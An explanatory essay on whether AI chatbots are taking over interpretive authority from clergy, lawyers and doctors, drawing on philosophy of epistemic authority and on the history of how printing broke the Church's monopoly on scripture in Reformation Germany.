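# AI as Interpreter of Scripture, Law and Science: Who Gains and Loses Authority

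## What it means to interpret with authority

Few people read a scripture, a statute or a body of research without help. For centuries that help came from clergy, from lawyers and judges, and from scientists and the doctors who follow their work. AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, now provide some of it. They run on large language models ("models" for short), which are AI systems trained on text to produce text. A model that a company offers to the public as a general-purpose chatbot is called an assistant. When people ask an assistant what these texts mean, some of the older interpreters' authority may pass to the assistant and the company behind it, or may spread so widely that nobody has much. Europeans debated a similar question when printing made books cheap.

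Suppose a retired woman of seventy-six asks a chatbot three questions in one evening. She asks what the rock is when Jesus tells Peter in the Gospel of Matthew that "on this rock I will build my church". A levee near her house has given way in a storm and her home insurance excludes damage from "flood", so she asks whether she can still claim for the ground floor. Her neighbour takes a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and she asks whether research shows any benefit in starting one at her age.

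A generation ago, she would have taken the verse to her priest or minister. She would have taken the clause to her insurance agent and then, if she disliked the answer, to a lawyer. She would have asked her doctor about the statin, and the doctor probably wouldn't have read the trials but would have had a fair idea of the guidelines. Each of these people had someone above or behind them: a bishop, a court that could prove the lawyer wrong, or a panel of specialists.

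### Taking someone's word

An epistemic authority is a person or institution whose word others accept in place of their own judgment on a subject. The key idea in this definition, that the authority's word replaces a person's own judgment, comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) describes two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, who hears the reasons on both sides and decides. A party who then treats the decision as one more reason to weigh alongside the original ones has missed the point of arbitration. Raz uses the term "pre-emption" for the way an authority's decision replaces the reasons the authority has already weighed. An authority normally earns that role if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by deciding for themselves.

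Raz was writing about what to do. *Epistemic Authority* (2012), by Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher of knowledge and religion, applies the idea to what to believe. For Zagzebski, an authority's belief gives a layperson a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces the layperson's other reasons rather than adding to them. To be justified, the layperson must judge, taking care to reach the truth, that believing the authority is more likely to yield true beliefs than working the matter out alone. Zagzebski's second test is whether a belief taken from the authority would survive the layperson's later reflection better than one the layperson had formed alone.

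Replacing your own judgment with an expert's can work better than weighing the two against each other. Suppose a doctor answers two-option questions correctly 90% of the time, a patient does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of a hundred questions, they will disagree on 34, with the doctor right on 27 of those and the patient right on 7. The patient will get 90 questions right if she always defers, 70 if she never does, and somewhere in between if she defers at random. She therefore gains by not deferring only if she can tell which seven disagreements she is right about.

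Sometimes she can. The woman with the statin question knows what other drugs she takes, and a general answer about her age group doesn't replace that knowledge. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to pre-emption more broadly, arguing that people who have set aside all their own reasons cannot notice when an authority has told them something absurd or monstrous. Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh.

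Sijuwade's *On the Interpretation of Scripture* applies Zagzebski's theory to the reading of scripture. It defends a method that the philosopher Richard Swinburne drew from the early Church. Readers take a biblical passage literally unless that would contradict central Christian doctrine or scientific or historical truth, in which case they take it metaphorically. The method works only if someone can say what the central doctrines are and have others accept it. Sijuwade uses Zagzebski's account to argue that the Church has that authority.

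### Being right and having the last word

On Zagzebski's account, accuracy justifies deference. Many interpreters also have the standing to decide, which is separate from accuracy. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final". After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, property owners in New Orleans went to court over "flood", the same word that appears in the retired woman's policy. A federal trial judge found it unclear whether the word covered water from levees that had failed through negligence, and courts generally read unclear insurance terms against the insurer. In 2007 a federal appeals court reversed the ruling and held that the exclusion was clear. The appeals judges' reading governed the claims, whether or not they were the better readers of English.

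Scientists have no such power. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that issues guidelines on prevention, concluded that the evidence was insufficient to weigh the benefits and harms of starting a statin at seventy-six or older. Patients don't have to accept that conclusion, and it will be out of date if a large trial settles the question.

Religious interpreters come in both kinds. In Islamic law, a mufti gives an opinion, called a fatwa, which a believer may generally pass over in favour of another mufti's, while a qadi, or judge, gives a ruling that binds the parties. In the Catholic Church, the Second Vatican Council declared in 1965 that authentic interpretation of the word of God belongs to the Church's teaching office alone. Baptists recognise no such office. Popes have rested their claim to authority partly on the verse about the rock, so anyone who rules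 on its meaning is also ruling on who has the authority to interpret scripture.

An assistant has no standing of this sort unless an institution gives it some. Even a good answer on the flood clause binds neither the insurer nor the court. An assistant can still be reliable, but measuring its reliability requires something to check its answers against. Answers about the statin can be checked against later trials, and answers about the clause against court rulings. Believers share no such standard for what Jesus meant in the verse, so an answer about the verse can be judged right or wrong only if the question is what a particular group, such as Catholics or Baptists, holds.

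### Whether a model can be an authority

Raz separates authority that people in fact accept from authority that is legitimate. An AI model has the first kind if enough people take its word in place of their own judgment. Philosophers disagree about whether it could have legitimate authority.

*Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (Rico Hauswald, 2025) argues for revising the concept of epistemic authority so that it can include AI systems. On the standard picture, an authority holds a belief and deliberately passes it on to a layperson by testimony. A model doesn't qualify if, as is commonly held, it has neither beliefs nor intentions. But for Raz, and in the first of Zagzebski's tests, the reason to defer is that the layperson does better by deferring, which can be true even if the authority has no mind. If a model's answers about drug trials are right more often than the patient's own guesses,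 the patient has the same reason to defer to it as to the doctor.

The reply is that a system without knowledge or understanding deserves no such respect, however often its answers are right. People accept a thermometer's reading over their own guess, but nobody calls the thermometer an authority. Zagzebski's larger argument gives this reply some support. She argues that people who trust their own faculties must, to be consistent, trust others who have the same faculties and use them with the same care. This reasoning is hard to extend to a model when nobody is sure that it cares about the truth or about anything else. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues raised a related worry in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), arguing that readers supply the meaning and intent they seem to find in a model's text.

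Understanding a clause is useful because it lets an interpreter explain the wording, apply it to a case the drafters never foresaw, and notice when a question rests on a confusion. One can test for these abilities without settling what goes on inside the interpreter. Current models pass many such tests while a thermometer fails them all, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. The objection has more force when it concerns who answers for mistakes. A bishop can remove a priest who misleads parishioners, and a client can sue a negligent lawyer. Nobody can discipline a model in this way, and anyone with a complaint has to go to the company that made the model.

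### How a model's answer gets made

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the conversation so far, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The maker can shape those probabilities at several points. It chooses the training text, and a tradition with centuries of commentary in English on the web will influence the model more than one that teaches mostly by word of mouth. It then trains the model further, rewarding the kinds of answer preferred by human raters or by other models working from written principles. Chloe Lubinski, who leads research on "wisdom traditions" at the AI company Anthropic, says in *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* that the company takes care not to align its model with any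 one tradition. A devout believer in one of them might well have decided otherwise. The maker, or a business building on the model, also places written instructions ahead of the user's question, which can make the same model answer as a Catholic catechist or as a secular historian. Finally, the system may search the web or a chosen library and add what it finds to the text the model works from, so whoever chooses the library strongly influences the answer.

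### Ways to answer a disputed question

The maker's choices matter most where competent readers disagree. Asked about the rock, an assistant can give a verdict, which names one reading as correct, such as that the rock is Peter. It can instead give a survey of views, which sets out the main readings without choosing among them. Catholics take the rock to be Peter, whose office passes to the popes, while many Protestants take it to be the faith Peter has just professed, or Christ himself. An attributed answer gives one reading and credits it to a named tradition, court or body, for instance that the Catholic Church teaches that the rock is Peter. In a refusal, the assistant declines to answer because of the subject, perhaps saying that it does not discuss religion.

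A verdict by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made the news in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (2026) reports that Grok described Jesus as the Son of God in response to a user's request, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then warned against treating AI as a religious authority. If Grok had said that Christians believe Jesus is the Son of God, it would have given an attributed answer instead of a verdict, and the statement probably would not have made the news.

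A survey of views still requires somebody to decide which readings count as the main ones, which comes first and how much room each gets, so it is less modest than it looks. An answer attributed to one tradition avoids these choices if the user has named that tradition, but otherwise the assistant has to guess the user's tradition or pick one.

Refusal differs from abstention, in which the assistant declines because the model lacks the reliable information needed to answer. Suppose the woman asks what a minor fifth-century bishop wrote about the verse, and the model has no dependable record of it. An assistant that says so is abstaining. Better sources would let it answer, but they would not change a refusal. The two can look identical on the screen, so she may not know whether to rephrase the question or ask a person. An assistant that answers the statin question by saying that the evidence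 is insufficient for people aged seventy-six and over is neither refusing nor abstaining. It is giving a verdict on the state of the research, which she can check.

### How many people ask

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026). Religion is a small part of what they ask about. OpenAI analysed requests from September 2025 to September 2026 and found about 70 million a week on religion, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). About 22 million of these were about studying religious texts. Another 16 million were about practices and holidays, and a similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Islam made up 45% of the total and Christianity 34%, followed by Hinduism (4%), Judaism (2%) and Buddhism (1%). Nearly half of the requests about Christianity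 concerned Bible passages, which is eleven or twelve million a week.

The five religions in these figures add up to 86%, which leaves about ten million requests a week for everything else. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, points out that OpenAI does not explain how it recognises and counts requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* notes that some of the people asking may be trying to learn about a faith other than their own, so a question about Islam need not come from a Muslim.

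A count of requests also cannot show that ChatGPT has become a default interpreter, the source most people consult first, and often last, to learn what a text means. The count doesn't record whether the person believed the answer or went on to ask an imam. OpenAI says that people use the chatbot to deepen their understanding of their faith, and that AI should not become an arbiter of religious truth, but the published counts provide no evidence either way about what users do with the answers.

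Health questions are far more common. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that they make up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, that one in four regular users asks one every week, and that more than 40 million people ask one every day. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, which also counted wellness questions, put the number of people asking at over 230 million a week. That number has since passed 300 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

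Some of this traffic is close to legal interpretation. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported from OpenAI's figures that users send 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance, including how to compare plans and handle claims, and that some use ChatGPT to appeal an insurer's denial. Many of these questions presumably depend on what a clause means. Axios also reported that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, when the retired woman's doctor would not have answered the phone.

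## How printing broke the Church's monopoly on scripture in Germany

In 1500 the Catholic Church held an interpretive monopoly over scripture in western Europe, meaning that in practice it controlled which readings counted as valid. Forty years later, pastors across much of Germany were preaching readings that would have put them on trial in 1500, often with the backing of their prince or city council. Historians have long argued over how much of this change printing caused. Since about 2010 economists have tried to measure it, and their work comes close to testing whether cheaper access to a text changes who gets to interpret it.

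### How the Church kept control

The Bible was for most purposes a Latin book, and few people read Latin. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, argue that the Church and secular rulers had reason to keep Latin dominant because it was a source of their power. Ordinary believers learned scripture through sermons, pictures and the liturgy.

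Theologians could disagree within limits, and *Causes and Consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016) describes how the Church enforced those limits. From the thirteenth century, Dominican friars, who trained and often taught at universities, preached orthodox doctrine, identified heretics and in many places helped run the Inquisition. Secular rulers supplied much of the force. In 1197 a Church council decreed death by burning for the Waldensians, who objected to the wealth of the clergy. In 1415 the Church burned Jan Hus, a Prague preacher who wanted the Church to return to its biblical origins.

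Using force was expensive, though, and Becker and colleagues think the monopoly was most secure where the Church hardly needed to use it. People who believed that the Church controlled the only route to salvation had no reason to want a rival interpretation of scripture.

### Cheap books, then cheap pamphlets

Johann Gutenberg's workshop in Mainz was selling a printed Latin Bible by 1455. By 1500 Europe's presses had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. Book prices fell by about 85%, according to historians cited by the economist Jared Rubin in *Printing and Protestants* (2012).

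None of this hurt the Church at first. It was one of the printers' best customers, ordering service books, ordinances and indulgences, which were certificates it sold to remit punishment for sin. Binzel and colleagues calculate that only a third of works printed in the decade before 1517 were in the vernacular.

In October 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated ninety-five theses against the trade in indulgences. By the end of the year printers as far away as Basel had published his writings, and by January 1518 papal theologians in Rome were examining the theses, as Zhao (2023) recounts in *Rethinking “Distance From”*. Rubin puts the thirty works that Luther published between 1517 and 1520 at more than 300,000 copies, or about ten thousand each.

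The quarrel soon turned to who may interpret scripture. In 1519, Luther debated the pope's supremacy with the theologian Johann Eck at Leipzig, where they argued over the verse about the rock (Matthew 16:18). A year later, in *To the Christian Nobility of the German Nation*, Luther rejected the claim that only the pope may interpret scripture.

Most of these arguments appeared in pamphlets, which were typically about eight pages long, cheap and easy to hide. Transport was expensive and there was no copyright, so printers in other cities reset the text and sold their own editions. Zhao cites historians' estimates that printers produced at least 10,000 pamphlet editions between 1500 and 1530, averaging 1,250 copies or more each, and some ten million copies from 1518 to 1530 alone. A sample of about 5,000 surviving editions includes 904 by Luther. Of these, 86.5% are in German, and nearly half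 came from presses more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg.

Most Germans could not read the pamphlets. Rubin (2011), in a January draft of *Printing and Protestants*, quotes the historian Euan Cameron's estimate that literacy may not have passed 30% in the most sophisticated towns and that 5 to 10% was closer to the norm. People therefore heard the pamphlets read aloud in inns, workshops and marketplaces. Luther addressed one of them to "all who read or hear this little book". A neighbour who could read must have been the new interpreter for many listeners.

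Luther published his German New Testament in 1522 and the complete Bible in 1534. Printers had already issued eighteen German editions since 1466, but Luther translated from the Greek and Hebrew instead of the Church's Latin, and wrote a German close to speech that people in different regions could follow. Readers could now read scripture without a priest's explanation, but they still received Luther's interpretation along with the text. He supplied prefaces and marginal notes, and where Paul writes in Romans 3:28 that a person is justified by faith, Luther wrote "by faith alone", adding a word that was central to his theology.

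### Rubin's test

Of the German-speaking cities that printed most in the 1480s and 1490s, 60% had turned Protestant by 1530, compared with about a third of German-speaking cities overall. Printing may not have caused the difference, since printers went where the customers were, and a rich, self-governing city might have welcomed Luther even without a press. Rubin (2014), in the published version of *Printing and Protestants*, tried to isolate the press's effect and concluded that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points.

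Becker and colleagues list the sample as 352 cities in the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation of princely states and self-governing cities that covered Germany and some of its neighbours. Rubin's 2012 draft, which used cities across central and western Europe, describes the method. Rubin recorded whether each city had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. Rubin's controls included population, the presence of a university or bishop, access to water, political status, and distance from both Wittenberg and Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement.

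Without controls, cities with a press were less likely to turn Protestant. With controls, they were 9.4 percentage points more likely to have done so by 1560 and 11.0 points more likely by 1600, but there was no clear effect by 1530. If pamphlets started the movement, their effect should have appeared early. Rubin suspected that an unmeasured factor was hiding the early effect. For instance, towns with many literate churchmen would have attracted printers and also resisted Luther.

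To address this, Rubin used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, meaning a factor that affects whether a city has a press but has no other connection with its religion. Gutenberg's associates kept the recipe for casting metal type secret and carried it outward as they set up their own shops, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses sooner.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the cities near Mainz and 40% of those far away had a press, and that 45% of the near cities and 35% of the far ones turned Protestant. If nearness affected religion only by bringing presses, then 20 extra presses per hundred cities produced 10 extra Protestant cities. A press therefore raised a city's chance of turning Protestant by 10 divided by 20, or 50 percentage points. Rubin's regressions apply the same method with exact distances and all the controls. They first predict whether a city had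 a press from its distance and other features, then relate its religion to that prediction.

This method works only if distance from Mainz predicts which cities had presses and affected religion only through those presses. Researchers can test the first condition directly with data, but evidence can only make the second more or less plausible. Rubin checked whether distance from Mainz was related to a city's political status, the presence of a bishop, its growth or its distance from Wittenberg, and found no relationship. The division magnifies any error, however. If 4 of the 10 extra Protestant cities in the example had some other cause linked to distance, the true effect would be 30 points, not 50.

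The estimates vary considerably between versions. Rubin's June 2011 draft of *Printing and Protestants* counted any city within ten miles of a press. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, by Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, later reused the instrument and also covered mechanical clocks.

| Version | Area | Measure of access to print | Protestant by | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
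| Rubin, January 2011 | Holy Roman Empire | Press in the city | 1560 | 19.5 |
| Rubin, June 2011 | Holy Roman Empire, narrower borders | Press within ten miles | 1600 | 57.4 |
| Rubin, May 2012 | European regions where religion varied | Press in the city | 1530 / 1560 / 1600 | 52.1 / 43.6 / 28.7 |
| Rubin, 2014 | 352 cities | Press in the city | 1600 | At least 29 |
| Boerner and colleagues | European towns | Press in the town | 1530 / 1600 | 79 / 62 |

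Dates, borders and definitions account for some of the spread in the estimates, and the statistical model matters too. The January 2011 figure comes from a bivariate probit model. When Rubin tried that technique again in 2012 as a check, the results were weaker. The estimate for 1600, the year to which the published 29-point figure refers, was negative, though not distinguishable from zero.

Zhao doubts that distance from Mainz is a valid instrument. By 1480 more than 120 cities in what are now twelve countries had presses, so distance can hardly have kept printing out of a city as late as 1500. Zhao also shows how easily distances mislead. Other economists had found that cities nearer Wittenberg were more likely to turn Protestant. Zhao reran one such analysis, replacing Wittenberg with 25 other places in turn, and 24 of them "worked", including Rome. Religion in Germany followed broad regional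 patterns, and distance from almost any point will correlate with a regional pattern to some extent. Zhao ran this test on the Wittenberg results, not on Rubin's, and Rubin did control for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich. Even so, the objection is serious enough that Rubin's work is much better evidence that printing had an effect than of how large that effect was.

### Rival printers

A different kind of evidence avoids the problem of distance. In *New Media and Market Structure*, Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold (2017) counted the printing firms in each of 191 German-speaking cities, instead of recording only whether a city had a press. They used a catalogue of all known books and pamphlets of the period, and identified firms from the printers' names in the books and from a biographical dictionary of printers. To sort religious works into Protestant and Catholic, they trained a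 statistical model on the titles of works by 459 authors whose allegiance they knew. The model classified 86% of those authors correctly.

Competition among printers was limited, since about four in ten European printing cities had only one firm, and where there were several, they often colluded. Dittmar and Seabold compared cities that had two or more firms in 1508–1517 with nearby cities that had one. That period ended just as Luther's theses were reaching the printers. The cities with competing firms went on to print about 265 more Protestant works by 1554, while the difference for Catholic works was about three.

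Because livelier cities may have attracted both more printers and more Protestants, Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths as an instrument for competition. A master printer's death broke up local cartels and let newcomers in, and its timing was unrelated to the city's appetite for reform. Each death between 1508 and 1517 was associated with about one additional firm, and each additional firm with about 134 more Protestant works and about 56 more Catholic works. Dittmar and Seabold concede that they cannot rule out an equal effect on both sides. Competition seems to have increased religious printing in general, and probably Protestant printing most.

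Their explanation is mainly commercial and has little to do with printers' convictions. City councils were at first hostile to Luther, and usually one printer in a city held the council's contracts. None of the contract holders they could identify was among the early printers of reformist works. Rivals without a contract had less to lose. Johan Knappe of Erfurt published both Luther and the papal bull condemning Luther, and in Strasbourg even the firm of Johann Grüninger, a committed Catholic, printed Protestant works.

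The effect was largest in cities with the least legal autonomy from feudal lords, as Dittmar and Seabold (2015) report in *Media, markets and institutional change*. A plausible reason is that a lord could pressure a single printer much more easily than several competing ones. In the 2017 draft, a city with one standard deviation more Protestant printing in 1518–1521 was also 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass a law establishing the Reformation by 1554. That figure is a correlation, although Dittmar and Seabold also report a causal link based on printers' deaths.

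Catholic cities also came to print more religious works in the vernacular after the Reformation. Binzel and colleagues compared printing in Protestant and Catholic cities across the Empire before and after 1517. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. In the first decade afterwards, Protestant cities' output of religious works in the vernacular rose by 50% relative to that of Catholic cities. Catholic cities followed more slowly, but by 1558–1577 their output was more than 50% above its level before the Reformation, so readers who stayed in the Church could also read about their faith in German. In the first two decades, the rise was steeper in Catholic cities close to a Protestant one, which suggests that the Church made concessions on language where it had a competitor nearby.

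### Princes, preachers and a sixty-year wait

Printing had existed for some sixty years before the break, so it cannot have been enough by itself. Of the ten European cities that printed most before 1500, six stayed Catholic: Venice, Paris, Rome, Cologne, Lyon and Milan. Dissent was not new either, since the Waldensians, the English Lollards and the Hussites had all attacked the Church's wealth or its clergy before Gutenberg. Boerner and colleagues suggest that the Hussites failed partly because they had no press to spread their case before the Church could react. Yet the Hussites defeated several crusades and in 1436 won a settlement that let lay people in Bohemia receive the wine at communion, which the Church reserved for priests. A movement with enough soldiers could therefore break the monopoly in one country without printing, but the Hussites never spread across the Empire.

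Besides the press, Luther had the protection of Frederick the Wise, who ruled his part of Saxony. Frederick seems to have remained a pious Catholic, but he resented papal interference and refused to hand Luther over to Rome. Pope Leo X at first held back from acting against Luther because he wanted Frederick's help in keeping Charles V from becoming emperor. Charles won the election anyway, and in 1521 an imperial assembly banned Luther's works. The ban achieved little in a federation where enforcement depended on dozens of princes and city councils.

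Some scholars think princes did more than pamphlets to spread Protestantism. Davide Cantoni's *Adopting a New Religion* (2011) argues that a local lord's calculations mattered more than access to preachers or knowledge of the new creed. Defying a Catholic emperor was dangerous, but less so if a strong neighbour had already done it. This would explain why Protestantism spread outward from Saxony. Zhao replies that the other half of Saxony, whose lands were interspersed with Frederick's, was a Catholic stronghold, and that several other territories converted about as early. The evidence for the neighbour theory also relies on distance from Wittenberg, so it has the weakness Zhao finds in distance measures generally.

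Rulers had something to gain from the Reformation. The economists Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman found that it led to the expropriation of many monasteries, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of the Protestant Reformation* (2017). Some princes imposed Protestantism on unwilling subjects, while others kept it from subjects who wanted it. Ordinary citizens had more say in the free imperial cities, which answered only to the emperor. Fifty of these sixty-five cities accepted the Reformation at least for a time, and Becker and colleagues credit agitators who won over guildsmen and burghers.

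Many of those agitators were preachers. In most places, clergy and educated laymen read the pamphlets, then preached what they had read to people who could not read. It is hard to say how much printing and preaching each contributed, because a city without printers could still get the pamphlets' ideas from a preacher who had bought one elsewhere.

Together, these conditions help explain the delay. For sixty years printers had mostly served the Church, largely in Latin. Then in 1517 Luther began giving them short works that sold well. His ruler would not give him up, and nobody in the empire could close every print shop. Printing probably mattered most because it spread dissent faster than the Church could suppress it. A city's rulers largely decided whether its religion then changed for good, which fits Rubin's finding that the effect of an early press faded as the century went on.

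### New churches, new authorities

Protestants had rejected the pope's authority, so they had to settle disputed verses among themselves. In 1529 Luther and Zwingli met at Marburg and could not agree on what Jesus meant by "this is my body". Luther held that Christ's body was really present in the bread, while Zwingli held that "is" meant "signifies". Both men accepted scripture as the final authority, but appealing to it could not settle a dispute about what it meant. This was an example of fragmentation, the spread of interpretive authority across a larger and more divergent set of sources.

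Luther wrote the Small Catechism of 1529 to give ordinary people a short summary of the faith to learn by heart. It goes through the Ten Commandments, the Creed and the Lord's Prayer piece by piece, following each piece with the question "What does this mean?" and an answer. In the preface, Luther tells pastors to choose one wording and never vary it, and to keep anyone who refuses to learn the catechism away from communion. The historians Richard Gawthrop and Gerald Strauss argued in 1984 that by 1529 Luther had stopped urging everyone to read the Bible for themselves and preferred to give most people the catechism, because he had seen rebels quote the Bible in the Peasants' War of 1524–25.

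Confessions did the same for the clergy. In 1530 Lutheran princes and cities defended their churches' teachings to Charles V in the twenty-eight articles of the Augsburg Confession. Lutheran territories later required pastors to subscribe to it, which made it a test of whether a pastor's reading of scripture was acceptable. To settle disputes among Lutherans over Luther's legacy, their theologians drew up the Formula of Concord in 1577, and about eight thousand pastors, theologians and teachers signed it.

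From the 1520s, city councils and princes issued church ordinances that gave these texts the force of law, fixed the order of worship and set up schools. Dittmar and Meisenzahl, in *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*, treat these laws as an early programme of public services and find that the cities that adopted them grew faster over the next two centuries. The ordinances also decided which doctrine the town's preachers and schoolteachers would teach. Becker and colleagues write that as Protestants kept dividing into rival churches, rulers everywhere reached the same solution, a territorial church with a local monopoly, headed by the prince.

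Germany now had several authorities on scripture instead of one, though most Germans still lived under a single authority. The Peace of Augsburg formalized this arrangement in 1555 by allowing each prince to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who could not accept the choice had the right to sell their property and leave.

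## Whether printing fed violence

Evidence that printing multiplied readings of scripture does not by itself show that it caused violence, because people can hold rival readings for generations without killing anyone. Luther and Zwingli left Marburg in 1529 still disagreeing about communion, and their followers did not go to war over it. Two years later Zwingli died in battle at Kappel, fighting for Zürich against five Catholic cantons. The cantons also rejected his view of communion, but they had more practical grievances too, since Zürich had cut off their grain and was pushing Protestant preaching into districts that both sides governed.

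### The Peasants' War

In 1524 peasants in south-western Germany began to refuse the dues and labour they owed their lords. By the following spring the revolt stretched from Swabia to Thuringia, and rebels were plundering monasteries and castles. Their best-known programme was the Twelve Articles, available in English as Sebastian Lotzer's *Grievances and Demands*. Lotzer, a furrier and lay preacher in the Swabian town of Memmingen, wrote it in early 1525 to summarise more than three hundred local complaints.

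Lotzer argued many of the demands from scripture. He wrote that serfdom was wrong because Christ had redeemed everyone with his blood, "the lowly as well as the great". Peasants would go on paying the tithe on grain, which they found in the Old Testament, but not the tithe on livestock, because God had created cattle for people to use freely. God had also given people dominion over animals and fish, so lords had no right to keep game and streams to themselves. Each community should choose its own pastor and dismiss him if he behaved badly. Lotzer asked the lords to release their serfs unless someone could show from the gospel that they were serfs, and he ended by offering to withdraw any article that scripture proved wrong.

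The offer left open who would judge the proof. The peasants asked Luther. His first answer, the *Admonition to Peace* of April 1525, still showed some understanding of their cause, according to bavarikon's *Martin Luther, Ermahnung zum Frieden, Augsburg 1525*. Rahel Micklich's historical introduction to a 2025 Oxford edition of his next pamphlet, *Against the Bands of Peasants*, explains that Luther thought peasants could protest against injustice by appealing to natural law, but not in the name of Christ, because a Christian's part was to suffer wrong.

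Luther had helped create the reading he was now rejecting. In 1520 he had written that a Christian is "a free lord over all things and subject to no one". He meant spiritual freedom, and immediately added that a Christian is also everyone's servant. The radical preacher Thomas Müntzer thought the equality of believers before God required equality on earth, and he preached this to the princes in July 1524. Luther had denied the pope the right to decide between readings, and he himself held no office that let him overrule Müntzer.

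Luther resorted to argument and then turned to the princes. From mid-April to early May 1525 he travelled through Thuringia preaching against the revolt, where he was threatened and mocked. In *Against the Robbing and Murdering Hordes of Peasants*, he then answered the rebels verse by verse. When they cited Genesis to argue that God had created all things free and common, he replied that Christ had told people to render to Caesar what was Caesar's. "Baptism does not make men free in body and property, but in soul," he wrote. He argued that because Paul commands obedience to rulers in Romans 13, rebels had earned death, and that anyone who could should "smite, slay and stab" them.

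On 15 May the princes' army killed between 5,000 and 7,000 peasants at Frankenhausen. Luther's pamphlet had come out only days earlier, too late to have started the campaign, but many readers held him responsible. Printers made this worse by separating the pamphlet from the *Admonition*. Luther had published it as an appendix to that work so that readers would see he had tried for peace first, but only two editions kept the texts together, while twenty-one printed the pamphlet alone. The first separate edition probably came from the press of Hieronymus Emser, a Catholic opponent glad to let Luther discredit himself. In July Luther defended the pamphlet, but he also condemned lords who were still killing peasants after they had surrendered.

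The Twelve Articles had spread just as fast. Printers issued about 25 editions within weeks, and Bader (2016) puts the total at around 25,000 copies in two months. German peasants had rebelled before, but usually in one district at a time. The historian Thomas Kaufmann argues in *German Peasants' War of 1525* (2026) that this revolt grew so large because print connected the districts and turned their separate protests into one war.

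Other historians raise two objections. *Luther on Peasants and Princes* (Kolb, 2017) points out that in 1524 townspeople probably knew Luther's ideas better than peasants did, so if his writings had caused the revolt, the towns should have seen more unrest than they did. Gerd Schwerhoff, whose work Micklich summarises, finds that strikingly few of the peasants' complaints concerned religion in the narrow sense. They wanted timber, grazing, hunting rights and lighter dues, and theology served mainly to frame these demands.

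Kolb's argument shows that Luther's ideas were not enough to start a revolt by themselves, but they may still have mattered to people who already had a grievance such as serfdom, which affected few townspeople. Schwerhoff's point is also compatible with Kaufmann's, because the religious framing may be what spread. The claim that Christ had freed all serfs gave every serf a reason to revolt, while a complaint that an abbot had broken a valley's custom mattered only in that valley. The revolt began months before Lotzer wrote the Articles, so they cannot have started it, but they plausibly helped it spread. A firmer answer would require comparing villages that the pamphlet reached early with those it reached late.

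### A manual for witch-hunters

The witch trials show what could happen when readers trusted an authority instead of breaking away from the authorities, as they did in the Peasants' War. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was much older, but the Church had discouraged trials for most of the Middle Ages. During the fifteenth century some theologians came to believe that witches had made pacts with the devil and were conspiring against Christian society. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, turned this theory into a practical handbook, the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), first printed in 1487.

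*Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, by Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, tests whether the *Malleus* helped to spread witch trials. They used data on 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire between 1400 and 1679, though their main analysis stops at 1650. They followed each city year by year until its first witch trial, and about a quarter of the cities held one. For each year, they counted the editions of the *Malleus* printed anywhere in the previous ten years, then counted them again, giving more weight to editions printed near the city. They counted people tried elsewhere and battles between the churches in the same two ways. The model also accounts for weather, trade links and self-government.

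The table converts their main estimates into odds. A figure of 2 means that a rise of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, doubles the odds that a city holds its first trial that year. The model gives an 89% probability that the true figure lies in the range shown.

| Measure, over the previous ten years | Odds multiplied by | 89% range |
|---|---|---|
| *Malleus* editions, anywhere | 1.3 | 1.03 to 1.7 |
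| *Malleus* editions, weighted by nearness | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| People tried, weighted by nearness | 3.4 | 2.5 to 4.7 |
| Battles between churches, anywhere | 3.6 | 2.1 to 6.3 |
| Battles between churches, weighted by nearness | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

In an average year, roughly one city in 900 held its first trial, so 30% higher odds means about one in 700. The example of neighbouring cities mattered far more. Officials in a town that had burned witches could tell officials in nearby towns how they had done it and that respectable people approved.

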